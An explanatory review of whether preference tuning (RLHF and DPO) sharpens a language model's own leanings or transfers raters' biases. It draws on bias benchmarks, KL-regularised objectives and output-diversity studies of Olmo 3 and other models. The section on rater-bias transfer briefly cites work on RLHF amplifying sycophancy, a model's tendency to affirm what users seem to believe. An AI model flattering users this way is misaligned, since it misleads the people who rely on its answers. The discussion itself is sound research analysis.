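# Does preference tuning sharpen a language model's own leanings or pass on its raters' biases?

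## What is being argued, and what do the terms mean?

A large language model is first trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. This last step is called preference tuning. Much of chat assistants' helpfulness comes from this step, but tuned models often show stronger biases than the models they came from. One possible explanation is that the people who judged the answers passed on their own biases. Another is that tuning makes a model's outputs less varied, and so exaggerates any bias the model already had.

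### The finding

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tests language models with three classic experiments on human judgment. The first concerns the certainty effect. People offered a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000 tend to take the sure $3,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, they tend to choose the second, which is worth more on average. The second experiment concerns the decoy effect. Shoppers choosing between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60 are more likely to choose the $350 phone if they are also offered a third phone that is worse than it in every respect. The third concerns belief bias, the habit of accepting an argument because its conclusion sounds right. For example, it is easy to accept that if all diamonds are gems and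 some gems are transparent, then some diamonds are transparent, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

For each bias, the team generated hundreds of prompts in two versions, a neutral control and a treatment containing the trigger. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model picked a designated target option, minus the share of control prompts on which it did. A model that picks the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20. Zero means no bias, and a positive score means a shift in the same direction as the human bias.

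| Model | Tuning | Certainty | Belief (valid arguments) | Belief (invalid arguments) | Decoy (dearer target) | Decoy (cheaper target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | instructions and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | none | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
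| Flan-T5 | instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The untuned models score near zero on the certainty effect and belief bias, unlike the tuned models. The decoy scores are less clear, partly because davinci almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were.

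Only one step in the table involves preference tuning, though. Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct were instruction-tuned on example answers, without comparisons between answers. The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 added RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method of preference tuning), and the certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67, while the belief scores rose much less. OpenAI did not publish how it trained these models, so Itzhak and colleagues could not say whether RLHF alone was responsible.

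The study is dated, since its newest model was GPT-4, and later work has complicated both sides of the question. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped instruction datasets between models and found that bias patterns follow the pretrained model more than the tuning data. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested the open model Olmo 3 7B at successive stages of its training with 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They counted a request as biased when the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 tries. The share of biased requests was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check,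 so raters did not cause that final rise.

### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces the base model. It can answer a question, but it may instead continue with more questions, because one question often follows another in internet text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts paired with good answers until it responds like an assistant.

A policy, written π(y|x), is the set of probabilities that a model gives to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Preference tuning starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the fine-tuned model, and keeps the model close to it during training. A claim that preference tuning strengthens a model's "existing" leanings is therefore a claim about the leanings of π_ref. The base model's leanings may be quite different, as the jump in the Olmo figures after supervised fine-tuning suggests.

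Next come the raters. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard way of turning such marks into a training signal. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, the reward, and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired contests:

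P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If it is 0, raters split 50/50; if it is 1, they choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time. Here, "the raters are indifferent" means that the two answers have equal rewards. The reward model is a second neural network, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising −ln σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over all the pairs, where y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

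RLHF then adjusts the policy so as to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a small β permits large moves. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a model trained only to maximize reward could end up always giving the same high-scoring answer. The exact solution is the reference policy reweighted by the reward.

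DPO, direct preference optimization, is Rafailov and colleagues' own method, and it dispenses with the separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs directly, with the loss

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. An answer's implied reward therefore measures how much training has raised its probability relative to the starting model. In principle, DPO aims at the same solution as RLHF, and both depend on the starting model.

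### Leaning, log-odds and entropy

Take a question with two possible answers, one of them the biased one, and suppose that a model gives the biased answer in 60 of 100 samples. Its leaning towards the biased side is 60%. (The bias score in the table is a different quantity, a difference between two such shares across many prompts.)

A leaning can also be expressed in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A 60% leaning has log-odds of ln(1.5), about 0.41, while an even split has log-odds of zero and a leaning to the other side has negative log-odds. The two explanations correspond to different changes in log-odds. Tilting, which is what a reward does to the reference policy, adds a constant. If raters favour the biased answer enough to add 1, the model goes from 0.41 to 1.41, a leaning of 80%; if they disfavour it by as much, it drops to −0.59, or 36%. Power sharpening multiplies the log-odds by a factor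 γ above 1. With γ = 2 the 60% becomes 69%, and with γ = 4 it becomes 84%. A 50% leaning stays there under any γ, and a 40% leaning shrinks, because sharpening favours the side already ahead.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For two answers, it is 1 bit at an even split, 0.97 bits at 60/40, 0.47 bits at 90/10, and zero when the same answer always appears. So a 60/40 split is nearly as varied as a coin toss, and a mild leaning has a lot of room to become a strong one.

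### Two explanations

The straightforward explanation is rater-bias transfer: raters prefer the biased answer itself, other things being equal, and the reward passes that preference on to the model. This explanation doesn't require a large or representative group of raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists their beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal history among the things that may have affected the labels. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) formalize the idea for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what the user seems to believe, and link its growth under RLHF to bias in the human preference data.

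Tuning can sharpen a model's bias even when the raters are unbiased. Suppose the reference policy already gives the biased answer 60% of the time, and the raters have no preference for either side. If tuning makes outputs more uniform for some other reason, the 60% may rise to 80% or 90%, and anyone comparing the two models will see what looks like a bias learned during tuning.

Both explanations can be partly true of the same model. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew opinion surveys to nine models and found signs of both. The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models lined up best with those of liberal, well-educated, high-income people, who resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI had described (though Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters behind the commercial models are not public). One of these models, text-davinci-003,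 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even on contentious questions where people within the same group disagree. Its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates and left out the other views in those groups. A shift towards the raters' opinions combined with a collapse onto one answer would produce this pattern.

There is also a middle case, correlated selection, in which raters reward a neutral quality such as clear writing, and answers on the biased side happen to have more of it.

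### The sharpening argument, premise by premise

In its strong form the argument runs like this:

1. Preference tuning lowers the entropy of a model's outputs.
2. Lower entropy strengthens the leanings that the model already has.
3. This happens whatever the raters think of the biased answers.
4. So a larger bias after tuning is no evidence that the raters were biased.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) documents a loss of diversity in Olmo 3's outputs that depends on the training data as well as the training method.

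Premise 2 is not always true, because a model can lose entropy without its existing leaning getting stronger. A model that moves from 60/40 to 10/90 loses about half its entropy, but its leaning reverses. If a model has ten equally likely wordings for each of its two answers and tuning cuts them down to one each, its entropy falls by more than 3 bits while its leaning stays at 60/40. The premise holds when the lost entropy comes from something like power sharpening of the choice itself, and then only for biases toward the answer the model already favoured. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that the log-odds of Alibaba's Qwen on a measure of favourability to China went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 afterwards. Sharpening the base model's leaning cannot account for that change, because it multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, which cannot change their sign.

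The same restriction applies to the 2023 finding. Itzhak and colleagues recorded one answer per prompt. For the base models, this was the likeliest of a fixed set of candidates, after a correction for each answer's general likelihood. For the tuned models, it was the text produced by taking the likeliest word at each step. Sharpening makes each prompt's probabilities more extreme but doesn't change which answer is likeliest, so sharpening alone should have left the scores about the same. Something else must have changed the top answer on many prompts, whether the example answers, the raters, or the switch in how answers were recorded.

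Premise 3 is too strong. If raters consistently mark down the biased answer, it gets a lower reward, and tilting then works against the leaning. A defender needs the weaker claim that a leaning can grow even when raters are indifferent. The closest published claim comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL penalty passes the reference model's bias into the tuned model even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In their example, the public prefers apples to oranges by 70 to 30, and the model ends up at 90 to 10. But that public has a preference, so the example doesn't cover indifferent raters.

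A bias that grows during preference tuning is evidence of biased raters to the extent that such growth is more likely with biased raters than without them. If sharpening enlarged every existing leaning as much as biased raters would, the growth would be no evidence at all. If sharpening does so only sometimes, or by less, the conclusion should be "weaker evidence than it looks" rather than "no evidence".

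### Why the answer matters

When a bias grows during preference tuning, the right fix depends on where the bias came from. If it came from the raters, the developer can recruit different people, write them better instructions, or collect more judgments on the questions they get wrong. If it didn't, those changes wouldn't help much, and the developer would look to the training objective, for instance by adding a term that rewards varied answers, as Xiao and colleagues propose, or to the model that goes into preference tuning. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which applied DPO and two related methods to Llama 3 8B and tested for bias against African Americans, reports that supervised fine-tuning beforehand "calcifies" a model's biases.

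In practice the remedies overlap, because the reward model is itself built on a pretrained network. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on the open model families Llama and Gemma and trained on the same preference data. The reward models scored value-laden answers differently, and it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the gap. With a smaller dataset, a developer could replace every rater and still end up with a reward model that keeps some of the pretrained network's leanings.

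## Does preference tuning lower the entropy of model outputs?

The sharpening argument starts from the claim that preference tuning makes a model's outputs less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, reports that Bai and colleagues found low entropy in the outputs of their RLHF models in 2022. Those models produced more positive text about every group, but their biases resembled those of the underlying model sampled at a temperature below 1. Sampling at temperature T raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 is therefore power sharpening with γ = 2, applied one word at a time.

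Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested the claim more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and then ran RLHF with a KL penalty of 0.05. For a second task, instruction following, they used models that another team had trained in much the same way. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared the answers' wording, meaning and logical agreement. Overall, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt and, to a lesser extent, the variety across prompts.

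Kirk and colleagues compared the RLHF model with its reference policy, the fine-tuned model, which is the right comparison for testing whether preference tuning lowers entropy. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that Kirk and colleagues found a fall in variety for summarisation but no meaningful difference for instruction following. The fine-tuned model for instruction following had learned from the answers of text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, so it may have had less variety left to lose.

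### Olmo 3, stage by stage

To find where variety disappears, researchers need a model whose developers released its intermediate versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used Olmo 3, comparing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all descended from the same base model, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Three of the versions form the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another three form the Instruct line, which answers directly. Its fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model and added about 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Six RL-Zero models went straight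 from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The team gave every model 15 tasks, ranging from maths and code to story writing and contested questions, and drew 16 answers per prompt. Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together, and the score is the average distance between all pairs of answers. It is 0 when every answer means the same thing. The base model averaged 0.32, and the finished models averaged 0.11 and 0.12.

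The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. PRISM consists of prompts on contested topics, TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K of school maths problems.

| Tasks | Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| All 15 | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
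| PRISM | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| PRISM | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| TruthfulQA | Think | −66 | −13 | 0 | 21 |
| TruthfulQA | Instruct | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33 |
| GSM8K | Think | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 |
| GSM8K | Instruct | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 |

Preference tuning (the DPO column) lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line, more than a third of what remained after fine-tuning, but by only 4 points in the Think line, or about a tenth. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO did little in the Think line because fine-tuning had already made the outputs so uniform. On some maths and code tasks, DPO even increased diversity. On PRISM, the set closest to political and social leanings, most of the loss occurred during fine-tuning in both lines.

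The Instruct line's 38-point loss at fine-tuning is a net figure. Fine-tuning started from a model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and training on more varied sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. So supervised fine-tuning can widen or narrow a model's outputs, depending on the example answers. Because the Instruct line started from an already tuned model, the two lines aren't independent experiments, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge.

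The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they had also learned much less than the finished Think model. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, against 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. We would expect models that changed so little to keep most of their diversity, so this result is weak evidence that optimising for a reward doesn't narrow outputs by itself.

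The sampling settings don't explain the losses either. The team sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's semantic diversity by 11%, while fine-tuning it into the Think model reduced it by 62%.

The 23-point loss at DPO can't be treated as a measure of what human raters do, either. The Instruct line's preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. The loss could also have come from the mathematics of the KL penalty or from a typicality preference, meaning that raters prefer text to which the reference policy already assigns high probability. The size of the drop doesn't distinguish between these possible causes.

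Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their written reasoning, to test whether it was causing the uniformity. They report that diversity did not recover and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, but their results for individual tasks are mixed. On the three summarisation tasks, skipping the reasoning roughly doubled the finished model's semantic diversity. For Reddit posts, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, though the summaries also got much worse. On PRISM, diversity barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10.

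### Entropy of what?

"Lower entropy" can mean several things, and only one of them is directly about bias. Suppose that every answer to a question takes one of two sides. The entropy of the whole answer then splits exactly into two parts:

H(answer) = H(side) + H(wording, given the side)

The leaning determines only H(side), which can't exceed 1 bit, while the wording of a paragraph can easily account for dozens of bits. So a model could lose wordings and keep its leaning, but it could also move from 60/40 to 95/5 with hardly any change in its total entropy.

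None of the four measures in the Olmo study is a direct estimate of either part. They describe variety at different levels:

- **Words.** This measure counts distinct words and short phrases, adjusted for the length of the text. Averaged over the 15 tasks, it rose from 0.42 in the base model to about 0.58 in both finished models, though it fell on GSM8K.
- **Meaning.** Besides the average distance between answers, the team calculated the Vendi score, which converts the same vectors into an effective number of different answers. It would be 16 if all the answers were unrelated. It fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.
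- **Logic.** A classifier judges whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. Scores above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreements.

In story writing, the finished Think model's word-level diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar in content even though their wording became more varied. Someone who measured only the words would have concluded that tuning had made the model more diverse.

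The logic measure comes closer to capturing a leaning than the measure of meaning does. It treats a "yes" and a "no" as contradictory even if the rest of the text is nearly identical, whereas the measure of meaning can place two such answers very close together. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09 on the logic measure, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers still contradicted each other on balance after losing 78% of their semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected a real spread of opinions or just incoherence.

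The earlier paper *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* makes a related distinction between variety in a model's next-word predictions and variety in the complete texts it generates. It reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. A fall in one is therefore poor evidence of a fall in the other.

### Removing mistakes or narrowing the rest

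Some loss of variety comes from making fewer mistakes, which does not make a model more biased. For example, a base model that solves a maths problem half the time will produce a wide range of wrong answers, and a better model will produce fewer of them.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated semantic diversity over all 16 answers and over the correct ones alone, wherever a model had at least two. If tuning had only removed mistakes, diversity among correct answers would hardly have changed. On GSM8K, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, and diversity among correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the drop remained when they excluded wrong answers, so the correct solutions had also become more alike.

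The paper's summary figures differ widely by task. Narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83.4% of the drop on IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements), 57–64% on the three maths sets, and, on two sets of programming problems, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Comparing only the base model with the finished models gives higher shares on some tasks, including more than 60% on MBPP, so the published figures presumably average over other versions too. The figures also have a selection problem, because a weak model rarely gives two correct answers to a hard question, so its figure comes mostly from easier prompts.

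This split doesn't apply to questions of opinion, which have no answer key. It does apply to some of the judgment tests in the first section, such as the belief-bias syllogisms. If tuning had mainly removed mistakes on those syllogisms, belief bias should have shrunk.

### Asking a model for a coin toss

Asking a model for a random choice with known odds measures the entropy of its choices more directly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, in 200 separate calls. It picked A every time. When they reversed the odds, it picked only B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

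The reversal looks like extreme sharpening, in which the model always picks the likelier option. Jang and colleagues also asked for 1 or 5 with equal odds, and GPT-4o always answered 1. Sharpening leaves an even split even, so the model must have favoured 1 before any sharpening, despite the instruction. On some targets, the log-odds between its top two options exceeded 14, which is more than a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

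To test whether tuning was responsible, the team compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They scored each model by total variation distance, which for a two-way choice is the gap between the share requested and the share produced. Averaged over five targets, the distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so this kind of narrowing can happen without raters.

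In the coin-toss test, Llama's distance from an even split rose from 0.05 to 0.41 after tuning (from 55/45 to 91/9), and Mistral's rose from 0.11 to 0.34 (from 61/39 to 84/16). Power sharpening would need a γ of about 11 to produce the change in Llama and about 4 for Mistral, assuming the tuned models favoured the same side as their base models. The distances don't show which side each model favoured. But tuning brought Llama closer to a 70/30 target, reducing its distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

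Jang and colleagues then followed OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, through its training. The mean distance was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On this measure, DPO increased the distance about as much as fine-tuning did. Vo and colleagues' count of biased requests in Olmo 3 also rose at every stage, though most steeply at fine-tuning. Each stage builds on the one before, so neither result shows what DPO would have done alone.

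Two controls suggest that the tuning itself mattered, not just extra training. A version of Qwen 2.5 that went through further pretraining, mostly on code, sampled slightly better than the base model (0.168 against 0.203). When the team gradually added back the difference between the base and tuned weights, the errors grew, and in Qwen the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

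Tuned models may still be able to describe a distribution fairly accurately when their own answers don't reflect it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the requested distribution in a single reply, the average distance was 0.03, against 0.52 when it answered one call at a time. They found a similar gap on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. The distance from the real results was 0.22 when the model estimated how the public would answer and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. In repeated trials, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer all 50 times.

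### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead of with the base model. They calculated the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's figure by the human one. If people split 60/40 on a question, two of them agree 52% of the time. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers match 100% of the time, so the ratio is 1.9. A ratio below 1 means the model varies more than people do, which the team calls over-dispersion.

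They tested four small tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were clearly too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, scored by structural similarity between programs, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

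This rules out the stronger claim that tuned models are always too uniform. It doesn't refute premise 1, since a tuned model can be less varied than its base model and still more varied than people. Some of the extra variety may be errors, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

The same experiments help to explain why fine-tuning narrowed one Olmo line so much more than the other. Skobelev and colleagues prove that if p is the distribution of the training answers, q is the model's distribution, and C is the chance that two answers match, then

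|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

A model that has learned its training answers well must therefore be about as varied as they are. The team fine-tuned all four models on real survey responses, and after roughly 3,000 examples every median ratio was within 10% of the human level. With fewer examples, one of the Qwen models became much more uniform, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered. Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow outputs in the long run, but a model trained on answers from two teacher models becomes as uniform as they are.

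### How much of premise 1 survives

Tuned models are usually less varied than their base models, so premise 1 is partly right, but it is weaker as a claim about preference tuning in particular. DPO removed a good deal of variety in one Olmo line and little in the other, and RLHF made no meaningful difference on one of Kirk and colleagues' two tasks. Anyone who attributes the whole drop in variety between a base model and a finished assistant to RLHF or DPO will often credit the wrong stage.

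Raters who compare answers after supervised fine-tuning can't have caused the narrowing that happened during it. The preference-tuning objective didn't cause that narrowing either, so the narrowing doesn't support the idea that RLHF or DPO sharpens what it starts from. Raters may still have had an indirect influence, because the teachers for the Instruct line included GPT-4, whose own training used human feedback. A model that copies GPT-4's answers could pick up the tastes of GPT-4's raters before its own preference tuning begins.

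A change in entropy doesn't show which answers became more likely, as the Olmo figures illustrate. On GSM8K, the base model's most common answer among 16 attempts was correct on 80% of problems. Sharpening can't change the leading answer, so it should raise accuracy to about 80% at most. The finished Instruct model reached 80%, but the Think model reached 93%, so training must have changed the leading answer on many problems. On TruthfulQA, accuracy per attempt changed little, from 10.0% in the base model to 8.1% and 8.6% in the finished models. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to about 19% in both finished models. That is roughly what one would expect if misconceptions that were already the most common answers displaced the remaining correct ones.

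In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately narrowed a model's answers in opposite directions. For each of six cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism, they trained one copy of the model towards each end, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. Whichever end they trained towards came to dominate the answers, even when the base model had leaned the other way. Each copy's training labels all favoured one end, so the experiment doesn't represent indifferent raters. Still, the labels determined which side the narrowing favoured.

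## Do the RLHF and DPO objectives strengthen a leaning when raters are indifferent?

Premises 2 and 3 are partly mathematical claims. RLHF and DPO share an exact solution, which is the model they would produce if training succeeded completely. If the raters are indifferent, that solution leaves a 60/40 leaning at 60/40. Real training falls short of the exact solution, and Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the learning process itself favours outcomes that are already likely.

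### The exact solution

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over every possible answer y. Rafailov and colleagues solve this in three steps:

1. Put everything under one sum by taking out a factor of −β. The objective becomes −β Σ π(y)·{ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β}.
2. Define a new policy π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β = ln π*(y) + ln Z.
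3. Substitute this into step 1. The objective becomes β ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on π, so training can change only the KL term. That term is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy tilted by the reward.

Dividing the probabilities of two answers makes Z cancel, which gives a formula for log-odds:

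ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The reference policy's log-odds appear on the right with a coefficient of one, while the reward gap is divided by β. Lowering β therefore magnifies the raters' preferences but not the model's existing leaning.

### Exactly indifferent raters

If every answer has the same reward, the second term is zero and the tuned model has the same log-odds as the reference policy, so a 60% leaning stays at 60%. With a flat reward, changing the model can't raise its average reward and only adds a penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds at any strength of penalty.

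DPO has no separate reward, so the result needs its own derivation. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, and write u for the difference between the two answers' implied rewards:

u = β ln[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)]

Averaged over the raters, the DPO loss on this pair is −p ln σ(u) − (1−p) ln σ(−u). Its slope is σ(u) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(u) = p, which means u = ln(p/(1−p)). Rearranging gives

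log-odds of tuned model = log-odds of reference policy + (1/β)·ln(p/(1−p))

RLHF leads to the same equation, because the reward model's loss has the same form and is minimized when the reward gap equals ln(p/(1−p)). When raters split evenly, that gap is zero. DPO also corrects drift. If the leaning rises above 60%, u is positive, so the slope σ(u) − ½ is positive and further training pushes the leaning back down.

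Power sharpening, by contrast, would raise the 60% leaning without any reward. Tilting could do the same only if the reward rose with ln π_ref, as it would if raters preferred more typical answers, but such raters would not be indifferent.

Tilting can also produce the earlier counterexample to premise 2, in which ten wordings on each side shrink to one and the leaning stays at 60/40. This happens if raters favor neither side but give one clear wording on each side a reward 1 higher than the other nine. At β = 0.1, the clear wording becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as each of the other nine on its side.

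### Nearly indifferent raters

Real raters rarely split exactly 50/50. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, rewrite the solution in terms of the share of raters p who prefer an answer:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers. With β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, and the model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. The exponent applies to the raters' shares but not to the reference policy, so the example shows the amplification of a rater majority, not of a leaning the model already had.

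By the same arithmetic, even a tiny majority of raters can shift the tuned model's answers. For an evenly split reference policy, the table shows how often the tuned model gives the answer that slightly more raters prefer.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50.1% | 50.1% | 51% | 60% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
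| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.999% |

Raters who split 52 to 48 are nearly indifferent, but tuning on their preferences at β = 0.1 turns a model's even split between two answers into 69/31. Power sharpening with γ = 2 produces the same 69/31 split from a 60/40 leaning. The preferred answer's share would rise to 83% at β = 0.05, the penalty Kirk and colleagues used for summarisation, and to nearly 100% at β = 0.01.

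So the precision needed to show that raters did not share a bias depends on β. Suppose preference tuning raises a leaning from 60% to 80%, a rise of 0.98 in log-odds. At β = 1, raters would have to prefer the biased answer 73% of the time to produce that rise. At β = 0.1 they would have to prefer it 52.5% of the time, and at β = 0.01 only 50.25%. A survey needs about 1,600 independent comparisons to distinguish 52.5% from an even split, and about 160,000 to distinguish 50.25%. At β = 0.1 or below, a few hundred comparisons that came out close to even would not rule out a bias large enough to produce the rise.

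The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues note that maximising r − β·KL is the same as maximising r/β − KL, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The table assumes that the reward gap equals the raters' log-odds, as it does when a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the raters' preferences perfectly and nobody rescales its output.

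Slocum and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they argue that a tuned model will choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if a person has no strong preference between them. By their own formula, a 50/50 preference contributes the same factor to both words, so the model keeps the reference policy's mix. At β = 0.01, a slight preference is enough to produce the effect they describe, but at β = 0.1, a 52% preference makes a model with an evenly split reference policy choose the preferred word only 69% of the time.

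Small rater preferences can just as easily work against a leaning. If only 48% of raters choose the biased answer, tuning lowers its rate from 60% in the reference policy to 40% with a penalty of β = 0.1, and to about 0.05% with β = 0.01. With the penalties that developers commonly use, a leaning of 60% persists only if raters favor it or are very close to neutral.

Removing the KL penalty makes matters worse, so blaming the penalty may seem odd. Xiao and colleagues consider a case where 51% of labellers prefer one answer to another. With no penalty, the model that maximises reward always gives the answer the 51% prefer. The stronger the penalty, the more it softens this outcome. Slocum and colleagues object that a stronger penalty also ties the model more closely to the reference policy, so a developer can't have variety without that constraint.

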